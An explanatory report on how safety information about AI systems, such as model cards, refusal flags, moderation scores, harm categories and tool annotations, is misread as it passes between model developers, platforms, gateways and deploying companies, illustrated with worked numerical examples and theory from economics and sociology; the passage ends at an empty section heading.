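# How AI safety information is misread when it passes between organizations

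## What safety signals are and how they pass between organizations

A safety signal is any statement, field or setting by which one organization tells another something relevant to the safe use of an AI system. It can be a two-hundred-page report on a new model, a paragraph of instructions, or a single word in a software response. Organizations need these signals because few of them build an AI product entirely by themselves. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks largely on their own, such as operating a browser or updating customer records. Almost all of the 30 rely on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. Apart from those three developers and some Chinese firms, the companies selling agents have to get both the model and the information about what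 it can safely do from someone else.

The producer of a signal is the organization that writes or emits it, and the receiver is the organization whose staff or software acts on it. An intermediary relays signals between organizations and may translate, shorten or drop them. The deployer is the company that runs the product for users, often on another company's model.

### One product and its suppliers

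A retailer might put a customer-service agent on its website to answer questions about orders and issue refunds. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh) uses a similar example, in which one organization provides the model, another hosts it, a client developer adds safety filters and company knowledge, and users personalize it as they use it. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) sorts the participants in such chains into infrastructure providers, data providers, model providers, intermediaries, user-facing firms and users. One firm may have several of these roles.

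The first safety signals come from the model developer. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic explains that it publishes a system card with each model release and a broader Risk Report, covering all its models, on a separate schedule. It also publishes a policy on what customers may do with the models. None of these documents is written specifically for our retailer, because they also have to serve banks, hospitals and hobbyists.

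The retailer may well rent the model through a cloud platform rather than from the developer. Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs one called Bedrock, which offers models from Anthropic, Meta, Mistral and others. AWS's customer guide *This content has been blocked by our content filters on Amazon Bedrock* traces refusals to the developer's safety training, the developer's acceptable use policy, and the platform's own protections. The platform may also run automated checks for violations of either company's policy, according to AWS re:Post, the company's question-and-answer site. So the retailer is subject to both companies' rules, and when its agent declines a request, someone has to work out whose rule or filter was responsible.

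A gateway, a program that gives access to many models through one interface, may sit between the platform and the retailer. Each developer has its own codes for why a model stopped writing, and a gateway translates them into one standard set. OpenRouter's *Standardized finish reasons* (2025) announced such a translation, with the developer's original code returned next to the standard one. OpenRouter's *ChatFinishReasonEnum* lists five standard reasons: the model called a tool, stopped normally, reached the length limit, triggered a content filter, or hit an error. The documentation for LiteLLM, another gateway, gives an example in which Google's Gemini returns a code for a malformed tool call, but the main field reads "stop", the word for a normal ending. The original code is kept in a separate field, and a programmer who never checks that field will treat the failed tool call as a finished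 answer.

The retailer, as deployer, then writes the agent's instructions and connects its order database, often with the help of another company's software. *Salesforce*, Härtfelder's article for the German technology site heise, describes how this works at one large supplier of business software. When a customer's request arrives, the Salesforce system builds a prompt containing the agent's role, its guardrails and the relevant company data. It replaces personal details with placeholders, sends the prompt to an outside language model, and checks the reply for toxic content and signs of tampering before anyone sees it.

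To issue a refund, the agent needs a tool, which a payments company might supply. The agent and the tool usually connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared interface that lets AI applications call tools run by others. Staufer and colleagues found support for it in 20 of their 30 agents. In MCP's terms, the retailer's application is the host and the payments company's program is the server. The server sends the host a description of each tool, including whether it can make destructive changes.

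End users receive the least information. Staufer and colleagues found no documented default on telling people that they are dealing with an AI for 21 of the 30 agents. Suppliers of business platforms generally leave that duty to the deployer.

### The kinds of signal

A model card is a document that accompanies a trained model and describes its intended use and how well it performs. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), most of whom worked at Google at the time, proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. They noted that electronic components come with datasheets giving their performance under different test conditions, and that machine learning had no equivalent. Their card was to be one or two pages long, with nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative results, ethical considerations, and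 caveats. They wanted results broken down by group so that a good average could not hide a high error rate for, say, older men.

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" includes two worked examples, one of which is a classifier that scores how toxic a comment is. Its card includes the line "Not intended for fully automated moderation," so a reader knows to keep a person involved in moderation. But Mitchell and colleagues hoped the same card would serve at least seven audiences, including model developers, policymakers and people affected by a model's decisions, and there is no reason to expect all seven to read it alike. They left the study of how different readers interpret cards to future work.

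A system card covers more than a model card. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the software company Red Hat, describes it as an account of the whole system (model, data, filters and product) and argues that risk arises from the whole system, not the model alone. In practice, companies use the terms more loosely. OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards for new models, Google mostly publishes model cards, and Microsoft issues "Transparency Notes" that do a similar job. Sidhpurwala and colleagues, who propose a format of their own, expect the lack of a common structure to confuse companies comparing products. A typical line in a system card reports that the model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of the harmful requests in a test.

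A system prompt is text that the deployer places before every conversation. The model processes it, and the user normally does not see it. Our retailer's system prompt might include the sentence "If a customer mentions self-harm, give the crisis line number and hand over to a colleague." This signal passes in the opposite direction from the cards, from the deployer to the developer's model.

A usage policy sets out what a developer or platform forbids, such as using the model for predictive policing, and what it requires of riskier uses. A licence gives the customer the legal right to use the model. One example is the end-user agreement that AWS attaches to other companies' models on Bedrock. The two overlap, so a company checking whether it may build something has to read both. AWS advises customers to do this with their lawyers before any engineering starts.

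A moderation score is a number that a filter assigns to a piece of text. Salesforce's *Toxicity Scoring with Models API* describes a score from 0 to 1, where a higher score means that the text is more likely to be toxic, not that it is more toxic. The filter also returns a yes-or-no field for whether it detected anything. Salesforce explains that "true" indicates high confidence, while "false" means only that the filter found nothing, so the text may still be toxic.

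A refusal flag is a field in a model's response that indicates a safety system stopped or declined the output. OpenAI's version is the value "content_filter" in the field that records why the model stopped. This value means that a filter caused content to be omitted, according to the description reproduced in *Module finish_reason*, a docs.rs reference page for programmers.

A tool annotation is a label that an MCP server attaches to a tool. The protocol's official blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), lists four yes-or-no annotations: whether a tool only reads data, whether it can destroy data, whether repeating a call has no further effect, and whether the tool reaches outside systems. If an annotation is missing, the receiver should assume a cautious default, so an unlabelled tool counts as one that can change and destroy data. All four annotations are defined as hints, which a host must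 not trust unless it trusts the server. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a page for programmers, states more strongly that clients should never base decisions about tool use on annotations from an untrusted server. How closely hosts follow this, and whether they ask before a destructive call, would need to be measured.

| Signal | Producer | Receiver | Decision it informs |
|---|---|---|---|
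| Model card | Model developer | Companies choosing a model | Whether the model suits the intended use |
| System card | Model developer, or the company running the whole system | Deployers, regulators, researchers | Which risks remain and which safeguards to add |
| System prompt | Deployer | The developer's model | What to answer, what to decline, when to hand over to a person |
| Usage policy and licence | Model developer, cloud platform | Deployer | Whether to build the product, and with what restrictions |
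| Moderation score | Platform or filter supplier | Deployer's software | Whether to show, block or review a text |
| Refusal flag | Model developer or platform, often through a gateway | Deployer's software | Whether to show the output, try again or pass the case on |
| Tool annotation | Tool supplier (the MCP server) | Host application | Whether to ask the user before calling the tool |

### Missing, false and misread

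A safety signal can fail its receiver in three ways, and they call for different remedies.

Safety information can be missing. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of public safety information on each of 30 agents and found nothing for 135 of the 240 fields. They wrote "None found" where they could find no information, and "None" only where they had confirmed that a thing did not exist. A deployer in a hurry could easily read "None found" as "None".

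A safety signal can be false. For example, a server might label a tool that deletes records as read-only, through malice or a programming mistake. Mitchell and colleagues conceded that the quality of a model card depends on the integrity of the people who write it. They doubted that anyone could soon standardize cards strictly enough to prevent deliberately or accidentally misleading ones.

A misreading occurs when a safety signal is honest and arrives intact, but leads the receiver to act on a meaning the producer did not intend. The two sides may differ over a definition, a threshold, a default, the scope or date of a claim, or whether the claim is a hint or a guarantee.

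The 94.67% figure quoted above is easy to misread. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports it for the model as a developer would reach it through the programming interface (API), with no system prompt. The figure was 99.53% on claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, with the company's own system prompt. The table labels both figures, but the model names can still confuse readers. Wherever that chapter distinguishes the two names, "Fable 5.1" refers to the claude.ai results and "Mythos 5.1" to the API results without a system prompt. Elsewhere in the document, the same names refer to versions of the model with stricter and looser safeguards, respectively.

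A retailer that builds on Fable 5.1 through the API could reasonably look up "Fable 5.1" and assume the claude.ai results apply to its own product. The failure rates in the two settings differ about elevenfold, with 5.33% of test responses failing in one and 0.47% in the other. The absolute rates should be interpreted cautiously because the test consists of harmful requests, Anthropic graded it conservatively, and both runs left out the extra safeguards used in production. In its discussion of child safety, Anthropic urges API developers to add safeguards through their own system prompts. It is unknown whether any deployer has made this mistake about the results.

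Real cases are often harder to classify. Simula, a Norwegian research institute, reviewed the system card for Anthropic's previous models in *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The review found that Anthropic had reported several declines in safety, but without prominence, beneath a reassuring headline. If a deployer is reassured by the headline and deploys the model, one could say that the deployer misread the card, since it included the facts, or that the headline was misleading. The review also found that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, so readers cannot rule out that those results are false signals.

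Gateways also make it harder to tell a misread signal from a missing one. When LiteLLM puts "stop" in the main field and keeps Gemini's original code in a side field, a deployer who overlooks the side field has misread the signal. If the gateway had discarded the original code, the signal would be missing.

The rest of this report covers misread signals. It discusses missing and false signals only where the evidence cannot distinguish them from misread ones. This is often the case, because confirming a misreading requires knowing both what the producer meant and what the receiver understood, and most studies observe only one side.

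### Why misreadings go unnoticed in a chain

People also misread one another inside a single company, but there the engineer who set a filter's threshold can talk to the engineer who acts on its score, and the company can test the two parts together. OpenAI controls both the model and the surrounding software of its ChatGPT Agent, and can see how people use it. Staufer and colleagues note that this lets OpenAI coordinate safety from model to product, at least in principle, and that the makers of most chat agents can't do this because they build on other firms' models.

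When a signal passes between companies, nobody on the deployer's staff wrote it, and the people who did may not know the deployer exists. Hopkins and colleagues describe an industry that grew with little shared planning and did not prioritize common incentives or shared language. A word like "harmful" or "blocked" can mean different things at the developer and the retailer for years without anyone having a reason to compare the meanings.

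Testing is divided between the same organizations. The developer tests its model without the retailer's prompt, database or refund tool, and the retailer tests its agent without access to the model's workings. Neumann and Singh surveyed how language models are audited and found that auditors mostly examine the model or the finished application, and seldom how the parts in between affect one another. An audit of the finished application may show that something went wrong without showing why. Only four of the 30 agents in the index had a system card written for the agent itself. AWS tells customers that the only reliable way to know whether a model works for them is to test it on representative data of their own. That is sound advice, and such a test will catch a model that refuses too often. It is less likely to reveal that the retailer has mistaken a filter's "false" for "safe", unless someone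 includes toxic text that the filter misses.

Organizations that contribute to the same AI system may each see only part of it. Neumann and Singh give a hypothetical example of a workplace support chatbot to which an employee writes, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. An outside service classifies the case as a mental health crisis, a language model writes a therapeutic reply, and the employee's passing stress ends up in a formal report. Each component works roughly as its maker intended, but the classification service's provider doesn't know that a positive result will trigger a report, and the employer doesn't see how the service decides what counts as a crisis. Such arrangements are common. Staufer and colleagues describe a similar problem with agents that businesses build on the HubSpot platform, where the platform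 provider cannot anticipate every use and the businesses cannot inspect the model.

Software also tends not to detect a misreading. A missing field may cause an error that somebody has to fix, but a valid value passes every check even if the receiver has misunderstood it.

However, Staufer and colleagues suggest that companies that cannot see into one another's systems may end up with more robust ones, presumably because they learn to take less on trust. MCP's rule about untrusted servers follows the same logic. Neither Staufer and colleagues nor Neumann and Singh measured how often misreadings occur within companies and between them, so the argument that a chain of companies is worse relies on the structure of the industry.

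## Theory: how an honest signal can lead to a wrong decision

A receiver can misread a label even when neither side is careless. Suppose a system can be in many states, and a producer has a rule that assigns a label to each state. For example, a filter supplier might label a comment "toxic" if its classifier scores the comment above 0.8. The receiver sees only the label and has its own rule for turning labels into actions, such as hiding every comment labelled "toxic". It chose that rule based on a belief about which states get that label. If the belief is wrong, both rules can work as designed and the receiver will still hide the wrong comments.

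The economics paper *Language Barriers* (Blume and Board, 2009) separates the same two parts of a message's meaning. The indicative meaning is the set of states in which a sender uses the message, and the imperative meaning is the action the receiver takes in response. The paper draws on the philosopher David Lewis, in whose simplest examples a message's meaning can be given either way, as "this is the case" or as "do this". Between organizations, the two meanings easily diverge because the producer determines the indicative meaning and the receiver determines the imperative meaning.

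A difference in meaning causes harm only if it changes what the receiver does. If a retailer's staff read every comment before publishing it, misunderstanding the label does little harm. Models like this one can show how misreadings arise and what would prevent them, but not how common they are.

### Six differences

The supplier's full claim might be "On 3 March, on English comments from gaming forums, our measure of insult exceeded 0.8, and this is our best estimate." Its software transmits only "toxic: true". The receiver has to infer the date, the kind of comments, what was measured, the threshold, and whether the label is a best estimate. It also has to decide what to assume when no label arrives. The two organizations can therefore read one signal differently in six ways, illustrated here with invented examples.

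- Definition, or what the word covers. A data supplier calls a set of chat logs "anonymized" because it has removed the names. The retailer thinks that nobody can identify the customers, and publishes the logs with the order numbers still in them.
- Threshold, or how much is enough. A developer calls a fault "rare" if it occurs in fewer than one conversation in a hundred. The retailer, which handles a million conversations a month, had one in a million in mind.
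- Scope, or where the claim holds. A developer tests how its model handles talk of self-harm in English, and the retailer relies on the result for its Polish shop.
- Default, or what the absence of a signal means. A filter omits its "flagged" field when it runs out of time. The retailer's software treats the missing field as a clean result and shows the text. Engineers call this failing open. Software that fails closed would have withheld the text.
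- Force, or whether the claim is a hint or a guarantee. A developer writes that its model "does not promise refunds above the limit", meaning that it usually behaves this way. The retailer then removes the limit from its own payment software.
- Date, or when the claim was true. The retailer approves a model on the strength of a test in March, and the developer updates the model in June under the same name.

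These kinds of misreading overlap, and one signal can be misread in several ways at once. Two filters with a category called "violence" may define it differently and also flag it at different thresholds. Readers of MCP's tool annotations may be unsure both how binding they are and what value to assume when one is missing. A missing signal counts as misread only if the producer gave its absence one meaning and the receiver assumed another.

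### The same flag on different traffic

With scope, a producer can state its figures exactly and the receiver can still go wrong. Take a filter that catches 90% of harmful items and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. A gaming forum uses it on posts of which 10% are harmful, and our retailer uses it on messages of which 0.1% are. Out of 100,000 items in each place, the filter would produce these results:

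| | Forum | Retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful items | 10,000 | 100 |
| Harmful items flagged | 9,000 | 90 |
| Harmless items flagged | 900 | 999 |
| Share of flags that are right | 91% | 8% |
| Share of unflagged items that are harmful | 1.1% | 0.01% |

The filter has the same error rates in both places, but almost everything it checks at the retailer is harmless, so most of its flags there are mistakes. A flag multiplies the odds that an item is harmful by 90 (the 90% divided by the 1%). This raises the odds from 1:9 to 10:1 on the forum, and from 1:999 to about 1:11 at the retailer.

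Suppose the forum suspends every account that triggers a flag, and the supplier truthfully advertises that 91% of the forum's flags are correct. If the retailer copies the policy, and each message comes from a different customer, 999 of the 1,089 customers it suspends will have done nothing wrong.

Whether suspension is justified depends on how bad it is to miss a harmful item compared with suspending an innocent customer. If the two are equally bad, the forum should suspend and the retailer should not. The same is true whenever a miss is between 0.1 and about 11 times as bad as a wrongful suspension. Above that, for example if the filter looks for credible threats to kill, suspending on a flag alone could make sense in both places. For most purposes the retailer would do better to have its staff read the 1,089 flagged messages and find the 90 harmful ones.

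For its flags to be as reliable as the forum's, the retailer would need a filter that wrongly flagged only about one harmless message in 11,000. But the retailer has more reason than the forum to trust that an unflagged message is harmless, as the last row of the table shows.

A supplier can help by publishing the 90% and the 1% instead of the 91%, so that each customer can calculate the equivalent of the 91% for its own traffic. The customer still has to estimate how much of its traffic is harmful and check whether the two rates hold there. They may not hold, because complaints about late parcels are worded differently from gaming banter.

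### Promises with conditions attached

Systems engineers use assume-guarantee contracts to attach conditions to a claim formally. *Pacti* (2023) gives the standard definition of a contract as a pair (A, G), where A is what must be true of a component's surroundings and G is what the component guarantees. A component fulfils the contract if G holds whenever A does. *Specifying and Analyzing Networked and Layered Control Systems Operating on Multiple Clocks* (2024) likens such contracts to component datasheets. A company like our retailer could work out how the whole system will behave from the contracts alone, without seeing inside anyone's component.

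In *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts* (2021), a state satisfies a contract if the guarantee holds in that state or the assumption A is false there. Suppose our filter supplier guarantees its error rates for English comments of up to 2,000 characters. If the retailer runs the filter on Polish messages and it misses every threat, the supplier has still kept its contract, because the guarantee covers only English comments.

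Contracts also give a test for updates. *Stochastic Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Cyber-Physical System Design Under Probabilistic Requirements* (2017) explains that one contract refines another if it assumes less and guarantees more. A new version of the filter that catches 95% of harmful comments, but only in comments of up to 500 characters, fails this test even though its catch rate has improved. A customer with longer comments should not switch to it without checking. The paper also extends contracts to requirements that hold only with a given probability, which any realistic promise about a language model would need.

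So contracts deal well with scope and force, and an engineer could write thresholds and dates into them too, but definitions are harder. A component and its contract must use the same variables, and *Compositional Cyber-Physical Systems Theory* (2021) points out that joining two contracts requires the names of the variables to match, not just their types. But two companies can both use the name "toxicity" for a number from 0 to 1 and measure different things, and the formal check would still pass because it compares names. Assumptions can also be easy to write but hard to check in practice. For example, a developer can write "assuming ordinary customer questions" without anyone having an easy way to check whether a given day's questions were ordinary.

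### What happens as chains get longer

Everything so far involves one producer and one receiver. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) models the longer chains that most products are part of. It represents a supply chain as a directed graph, in which each node is a model or a dataset and an arrow runs from each node to any node that depends on it. A component's parents are the nodes that feed directly into it, and its ancestors are its parents and all the nodes further upstream.

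A company usually knows the parents of its own component and perhaps their parents. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues assume it can see ancestors up to m steps away, and call anything that happens between more distant ancestors a hidden interaction. In one of their examples, a company fine-tunes a model on a purchased dataset without knowing that the dataset draws on the same source as the original model. The fine-tuned model may be overconfident on the shared material, and the company has no reason to look for the problem.

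Safety signals that are each correct can still mislead a reader who doesn't know how they interact. Suppose our retailer buys filters from two suppliers, and each filter misses 10% of harmful messages. If the filters' mistakes were independent, the pair would miss 1%. But if both suppliers built on the same base model, the filters may miss many of the same messages, and the pair could miss as many as 10%. Both suppliers reported honestly, but the retailer misjudged the combined risk by assuming the mistakes were independent.

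The main theorem in *AI Supply Chains* concerns explanations of automated decisions. The example is a hiring tool that depends on other companies' software to read and score résumés. When a rejected applicant asks why, the employer gives a local linear explanation, which lists how much the result would change if each fact about the applicant changed slightly. The employer can probe its own model but not its suppliers' models, because probing typically takes hundreds or thousands of queries and would multiply its costs. It therefore uses the chain rule from calculus and multiplies its own explanation by the one its supplier provides. If a year of experience adds 2 points to the supplier's score, and each of those points adds 0.5 to the final score, then the year adds 1 to the final score.

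Each explanation is an estimate with some random error. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues compare the combined explanation with the one that somebody with access to every model could compute. For a straight chain of d models, they prove that the expected squared error obeys

final error ≤ K^(d−1) × first error + L × (1 + K + K² + … + K^(d−2)),

where the first error is that of the model furthest upstream. K is a bound on how strongly each model responds to its inputs, plus a term for the noise in each explanation. L also grows with the noise. The proof assumes that the models are smooth near the inputs in question and that their responses have a fixed upper bound. It also assumes that the errors average zero, with the same variance everywhere, and that each is independent of whatever lies upstream. The result holds in the limit as the explanations cover ever smaller changes.

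Hopkins, Cen and colleagues summarize this by saying that error can grow exponentially with the length of the chain, and they construct a case in which the bound is exact. Exponential growth requires K to be greater than 1. With K at 1.5, a chain of five models multiplies the first error by about 5 and adds about 8 times L. With K at 0.5, the same chain shrinks the first error to a sixteenth, and the added error stays below 2 times L for a chain of any length. A long chain could therefore still give usable explanations if its models damp small changes in their inputs.

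The accompanying experiment covers width as well as length. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues built trees of small neural networks, in which each network received the original input and the outputs of several parents, and trained them on synthetic data with 12 features. They ran 50 trials with 100 inputs each. They computed the explanations with LIME, a common method that probes a model near a given input, using 50 or 100 probes per explanation. As the trees grew deeper and wider, the direction of the combined explanation diverged further from that of the full-access one. The typical squared error rose too, although it seemed to fall slightly for the best-explained tenth of inputs. An applicant who followed the combined explanation would consistently have to change more about themselves to reverse the decision.

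These results are trends in plots from toy models. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues call the training conditions "not necessarily realistic" and say untrained networks would have done as well, since only the explanations mattered. The experiment supports the direction of the effect but gives little evidence of its size in a real hiring system.

Hopkins, Cen and colleagues also reasonably advise companies to consider "information passing of any kind" along the chain carefully, but the theorem does not cover most safety signals. In the theorem, an explanation changes at every step because each company multiplies it by its own. A refusal flag can stay the same, because a gateway that forwards the original code next to its own translation adds no error, however many such gateways there are. The theorem's errors are also random, so a company can reduce them by probing more, whereas a company that has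 the wrong definition of "harmful" makes the same mistake every time, and more data will not correct it. Finally, the theorem describes how an explanation deteriorates when everyone in the hiring chain knows what it is supposed to mean, so it does not cover signals that people misread.

The closest equivalent for labels is a chain of intermediaries who each translate the label. If each of five intermediaries preserved the meaning 95% of the time, independently of the others, the meaning would get through all five intact about 77% of the time. The 95% is an assumption that nobody has measured, so this calculation is a reason to forward originals, not an estimate of how often meaning is lost.

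### Producers who would rather say less

A developer and a deployer both want a safe product, but the developer also wants to sell its model. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses what happens when a better-informed sender and a receiver want somewhat different things. It models cheap talk, where messages don't directly affect either side's payoff and the receiver cannot check them. In this model, the sender always divides the range of possible facts into intervals and reports only which interval the truth lies in. Under some further conditions, reports become more informative as the two sides' preferences get closer. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects errors in one of the original proofs, and the theorem still holds.

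Suppose the risk of using a model in our retailer's shop is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the retailer would like its staff to review a share of conversations equal to the risk, so 60% for a risk of 0.6. The developer doesn't want its model to look expensive to run, so it would prefer 10 percentage points less. The developer can't credibly report an exact figure, because if the retailer believed such figures, a developer whose model had a risk of 0.6 would report 0.5.

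Two broad labels can work. If each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from the review rate it wants, the dividing line between the labels falls at 0.7. The developer says "low risk" below that line, and the retailer reviews 35% of conversations. Above it, the developer says "high risk", and the retailer reviews 85%. A developer at exactly 0.7 wants 60% reviewed, which is equally far from both rates, so no developer gains by using the wrong label. If the developer wanted 25 percentage points less review than the retailer, instead of 10, even two labels would fail, and the retailer would learn nothing.

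The developer in this example is honest, because both sides understand the "low" group to include a model with a risk of 0.65. The retailer knows where the line is, so it reads the label correctly. But a less experienced retailer might assume that "low" means the lower half of the scale, and would then review 25% of conversations instead of 35%. A conflict of interest can therefore lead the two sides to use different thresholds, even when everything the developer writes is true.

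Real safety documents are only partly cheap talk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models of verifiable disclosure, in which a sender can withhold information but cannot lie. A sceptical receiver in those models assumes that withheld information is bad, which gives the sender a reason to disclose. A system card falls somewhere between the two, because customers can rerun some of its tests but have to take others on trust.

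Blume and Board argue that communication can be difficult even when the two sides want exactly the same thing. In their model, the receiver does not know how many words the sender has. The usual view, found in an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture on Crawford and Sobel's model, is that communication is easy when interests are the same.

In their simplest example, the truth is again somewhere between 0 and 1, and both sides want the receiver to choose a number that matches it. Some senders can send either of two messages, and others can send only the first. If half can send both, those senders use the second message when the truth is above about 0.62 and the first otherwise. On getting the first message, the receiver would choose 0.31 if it knew the sender had both messages, and 0.5 if it knew the sender had only one. Because it doesn't know, its best response is 0.43, which is wrong for both kinds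 of sender.

A deployer that sees only a gateway's "stop" is in a similar position, because the gateway may have had no better code for what happened. The abstract of the published version, *Language Barriers* (2013), adds that communication can be severely impaired even when it is common knowledge that both sides' vocabularies are adequate. Two well-intentioned organizations with adequate vocabularies can therefore still misunderstand each other if either doesn't know how the other uses its terms.

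Clearer communication is not always better when interests conflict. *Noisy talk* shows that in Crawford and Sobel's setting, a small amount of random transmission error can improve outcomes for almost every degree of conflict. This result gives little support for ambiguous safety labels, because the error in that model is random and both sides allow for it.

### When different readings are useful

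A well-known argument from sociology seems to contradict much of the above. *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (Star and Griesemer, 1989) concludes that "consensus is not necessary for cooperation," based on a study of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at Berkeley from 1907 to 1939. The museum's director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted data for theories of evolution and ecology. Its patron, Annie Alexander, and the amateur collectors wanted to preserve Californian nature. The university wanted prestige, and trappers wanted money. The museum succeeded even though they never agreed on what the work was for.

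Star and Griesemer attribute the success partly to boundary objects, which several groups share. These are flexible enough for each group to use in its own way, but stable enough for all of them to recognize as the same thing. They describe four types: collections that anyone can draw on, deliberately vague ideals such as the concept of a species, areas with a common outline but different contents, and standard forms. Their example of a common outline is California. The collectors' maps of the state showed trails and campsites, while the biologists' maps showed ecological zones.

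*Data Cards* (2022) describes its format for documenting datasets as a boundary object. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) suggests studying model cards as boundary objects too, over which data scientists and software engineers could negotiate. If this view is right, a model card's ability to give a lawyer and an engineer different things may be a strength, and a single fixed meaning could make it less useful to both.

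Besides boundary objects, the other half of Star and Griesemer's explanation was strict standardization of methods. Grinnell required his collectors to record, in a set format, where and when they caught each animal, and he gave them detailed rules for labelling and packing. They could disagree about evolution, but they had to use the same meaning of "location" because his maps depended on it. If some had written down where they bought a skin and others where the animal died, the maps would have been wrong and nobody could have detected the error from the labels.

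This suggests that different readings of a safety signal are harmless, and can be helpful, as long as each organization uses the signal for its own purposes and no one relies on another's reading. A shared collection of incident reports could work like the museum, with the developer looking for faults to fix, the retailer for settings to change, and a regulator for patterns across companies. But when a receiver uses a signal in place of its own check, the parts that determine its decision must mean the same thing to sender and receiver. Our retailer's software issues or blocks a refund based on a single field, with no chance to discuss with the supplier what the field meant.

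The museum also had advantages that AI supply chains often lack. Grinnell knew many of his collectors, most of the participants shared the goal of preserving California, and a specimen could stay in a drawer until someone corrected its label. The museum is also a single case, with no comparison to one that worked differently. Star and Griesemer acknowledge that they tell the story mostly from the managers' side.

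Later work on boundary objects is more cautious too. *Boundary Objects and their Use in Agile Systems Engineering* (2019) accepts that groups need not agree on what an object means, but distinguishes objects designated as shared from those that people actually use and manage that way. Publishing a model card only designates it as shared. *Innovation and Knowledge Sharing Across Professional Boundaries* (Kimble, Grenier and Goglio-Primard, 2010) found that go-betweens sometimes choose a boundary object to balance the groups involved and sometimes to control them. A cloud platform has a similar choice when it decides which of a developer's warnings to display. Star's own *Ceci n'est pas un objet-frontière !* (2010) objects that people had seized on the freedom of interpretation and neglected the rest of the boundary object model.

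## Controlled comparisons: harm categories, filter settings and refusal rates

To look for differences in meaning, researchers have given the same inputs to several filters, which label texts, or to several language models, which answer or refuse, and compared the results. Because the inputs are identical, consistent disagreement must come from the systems or their settings. These studies can show how easily a receiver could misread a label, but not how often that happens, because they don't observe anyone acting on the results.

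### How a filter produces a label

The Singapore government runs a filter called LionGuard 2 on its own AI services. An OpenAI model first turns a text into a list of 3,072 numbers that represent its meaning (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025, *LIONGUARD 2*). A small neural network uses those numbers to score the text for six kinds of harm: hate, insults, sexual content, physical violence, self-harm and other misconduct. A separate output scores the text as safe or unsafe overall. Software then compares each score with a threshold, which was 0.5 in the tests.

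Four of the six categories have two levels of severity. For hate, level 1 is a derogatory remark about a protected group, and level 2 is a call for action or violence against it. The filter estimates the probability that a text reaches each level, so a hate score of 0.9 at level 1 means the text is very probably discriminatory, not that it is extremely hateful. Salesforce's toxicity score can be misread in the same way.

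Even the outputs of a single filter may not be interchangeable. Tan and colleagues compared LionGuard 2's overall output with its category outputs on 43,075 texts. In 4.19% of cases, the overall output was "unsafe" although no category had passed its threshold. In 0.70% of cases, the overall output was "safe" although a category had passed its threshold. They call this mismatch conservative and conclude that no harmful text escapes. But a deployer whose software checked only the overall output would show the texts in that 0.70%, about 300 in all, that it would have blocked by checking the categories.

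### Why renaming the fields doesn't work

A company that changes filters would like a simple table that converts the new supplier's categories into the old ones. Tan and colleagues published such a table, and so did Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025) in *Lost in Localization*. The two teams, which overlap, both needed to test other companies' filters against Singapore's six categories. Some of their conversions appear below.

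| Supplier's category | Closest Singapore category |
|---|---|
| Azure: hate | Insults or hate |
| OpenAI: hate/threatening | Hate (level 2) and violence |
| Qwen3Guard: unethical acts | Hate (level 1), insults and misconduct (level 1) |
| Perspective: toxicity, severe toxicity, insult, profanity | Insults |
| OpenAI: sexual, sexual/minors | Sexual |
| Llama Guard: privacy, intellectual property, elections | None |

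Suppose our retailer hides insults but suspends customers for hate. If it switches to Azure's filter, a "hate" label could mean either, so renaming fields won't be enough for the software to apply the right rule. The retailer would have to check the original text again.

Merging categories loses information. OpenAI has a separate label for sexual content involving minors, which becomes "sexual" in the Singapore scheme, so a platform using the merged labels could no longer handle child abuse differently from adult pornography.

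Some categories in one filter have no counterpart in another. If the retailer discards Llama Guard's privacy label because its old filter had none, it will treat a text flagged only for privacy as safe. The new filter may also lack a category the old one had. Neither table lists a self-harm category for Google's Model Armor, so a rule that hands self-harm cases to a colleague might never run after a switch to that filter. Model Armor might still flag some of these texts as "dangerous content", but that label wouldn't trigger the rule.

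The conversions also involve judgement. Tan and colleagues map OpenAI's "harassment/threatening" category to violence, but map "threatening words", a category in the SORRY-Bench test set, to misconduct. They map Llama Guard's "defamation" to insults, although a defamatory statement, such as a false claim that a shopkeeper has been to prison, can contain no insulting language. Chua and colleagues accept that such mappings are imprecise, and mainly report whether a filter flagged a text at all. That is enough to rank filters, but not enough for a deployer with different rules for different harms.

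Researchers at Meta trained the first Llama Guard, introduced in 2023, on Meta's own harm categories, but the public test sets used other organizations' categories. A filter can score lower on such a test because it correctly follows its own policy.

Chua and colleagues also show how much a label can depend on language. Their test set, RabakBench, has 1,341 texts in Singlish, an English-based creole spoken in Singapore, with translations into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. They scored 13 filters by F1, a measure that is high only if a filter catches most harmful texts and most of its flags are right. A filter called WildGuard scored 78.89 out of 100 in Singlish and 2.32 in Tamil. A deployer that relied on the first figure for Tamil customers would have almost no protection. Most of the filters also flag Singlish talk of jumping onto the train tracks as serious self-harm, though it is commonly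 just an expression of frustration.

The scores shouldn't be taken as typical error rates, because more than three quarters of the texts are unsafe and the team wrote some of them to fool four of the filters it later tested.

### How far filters agree

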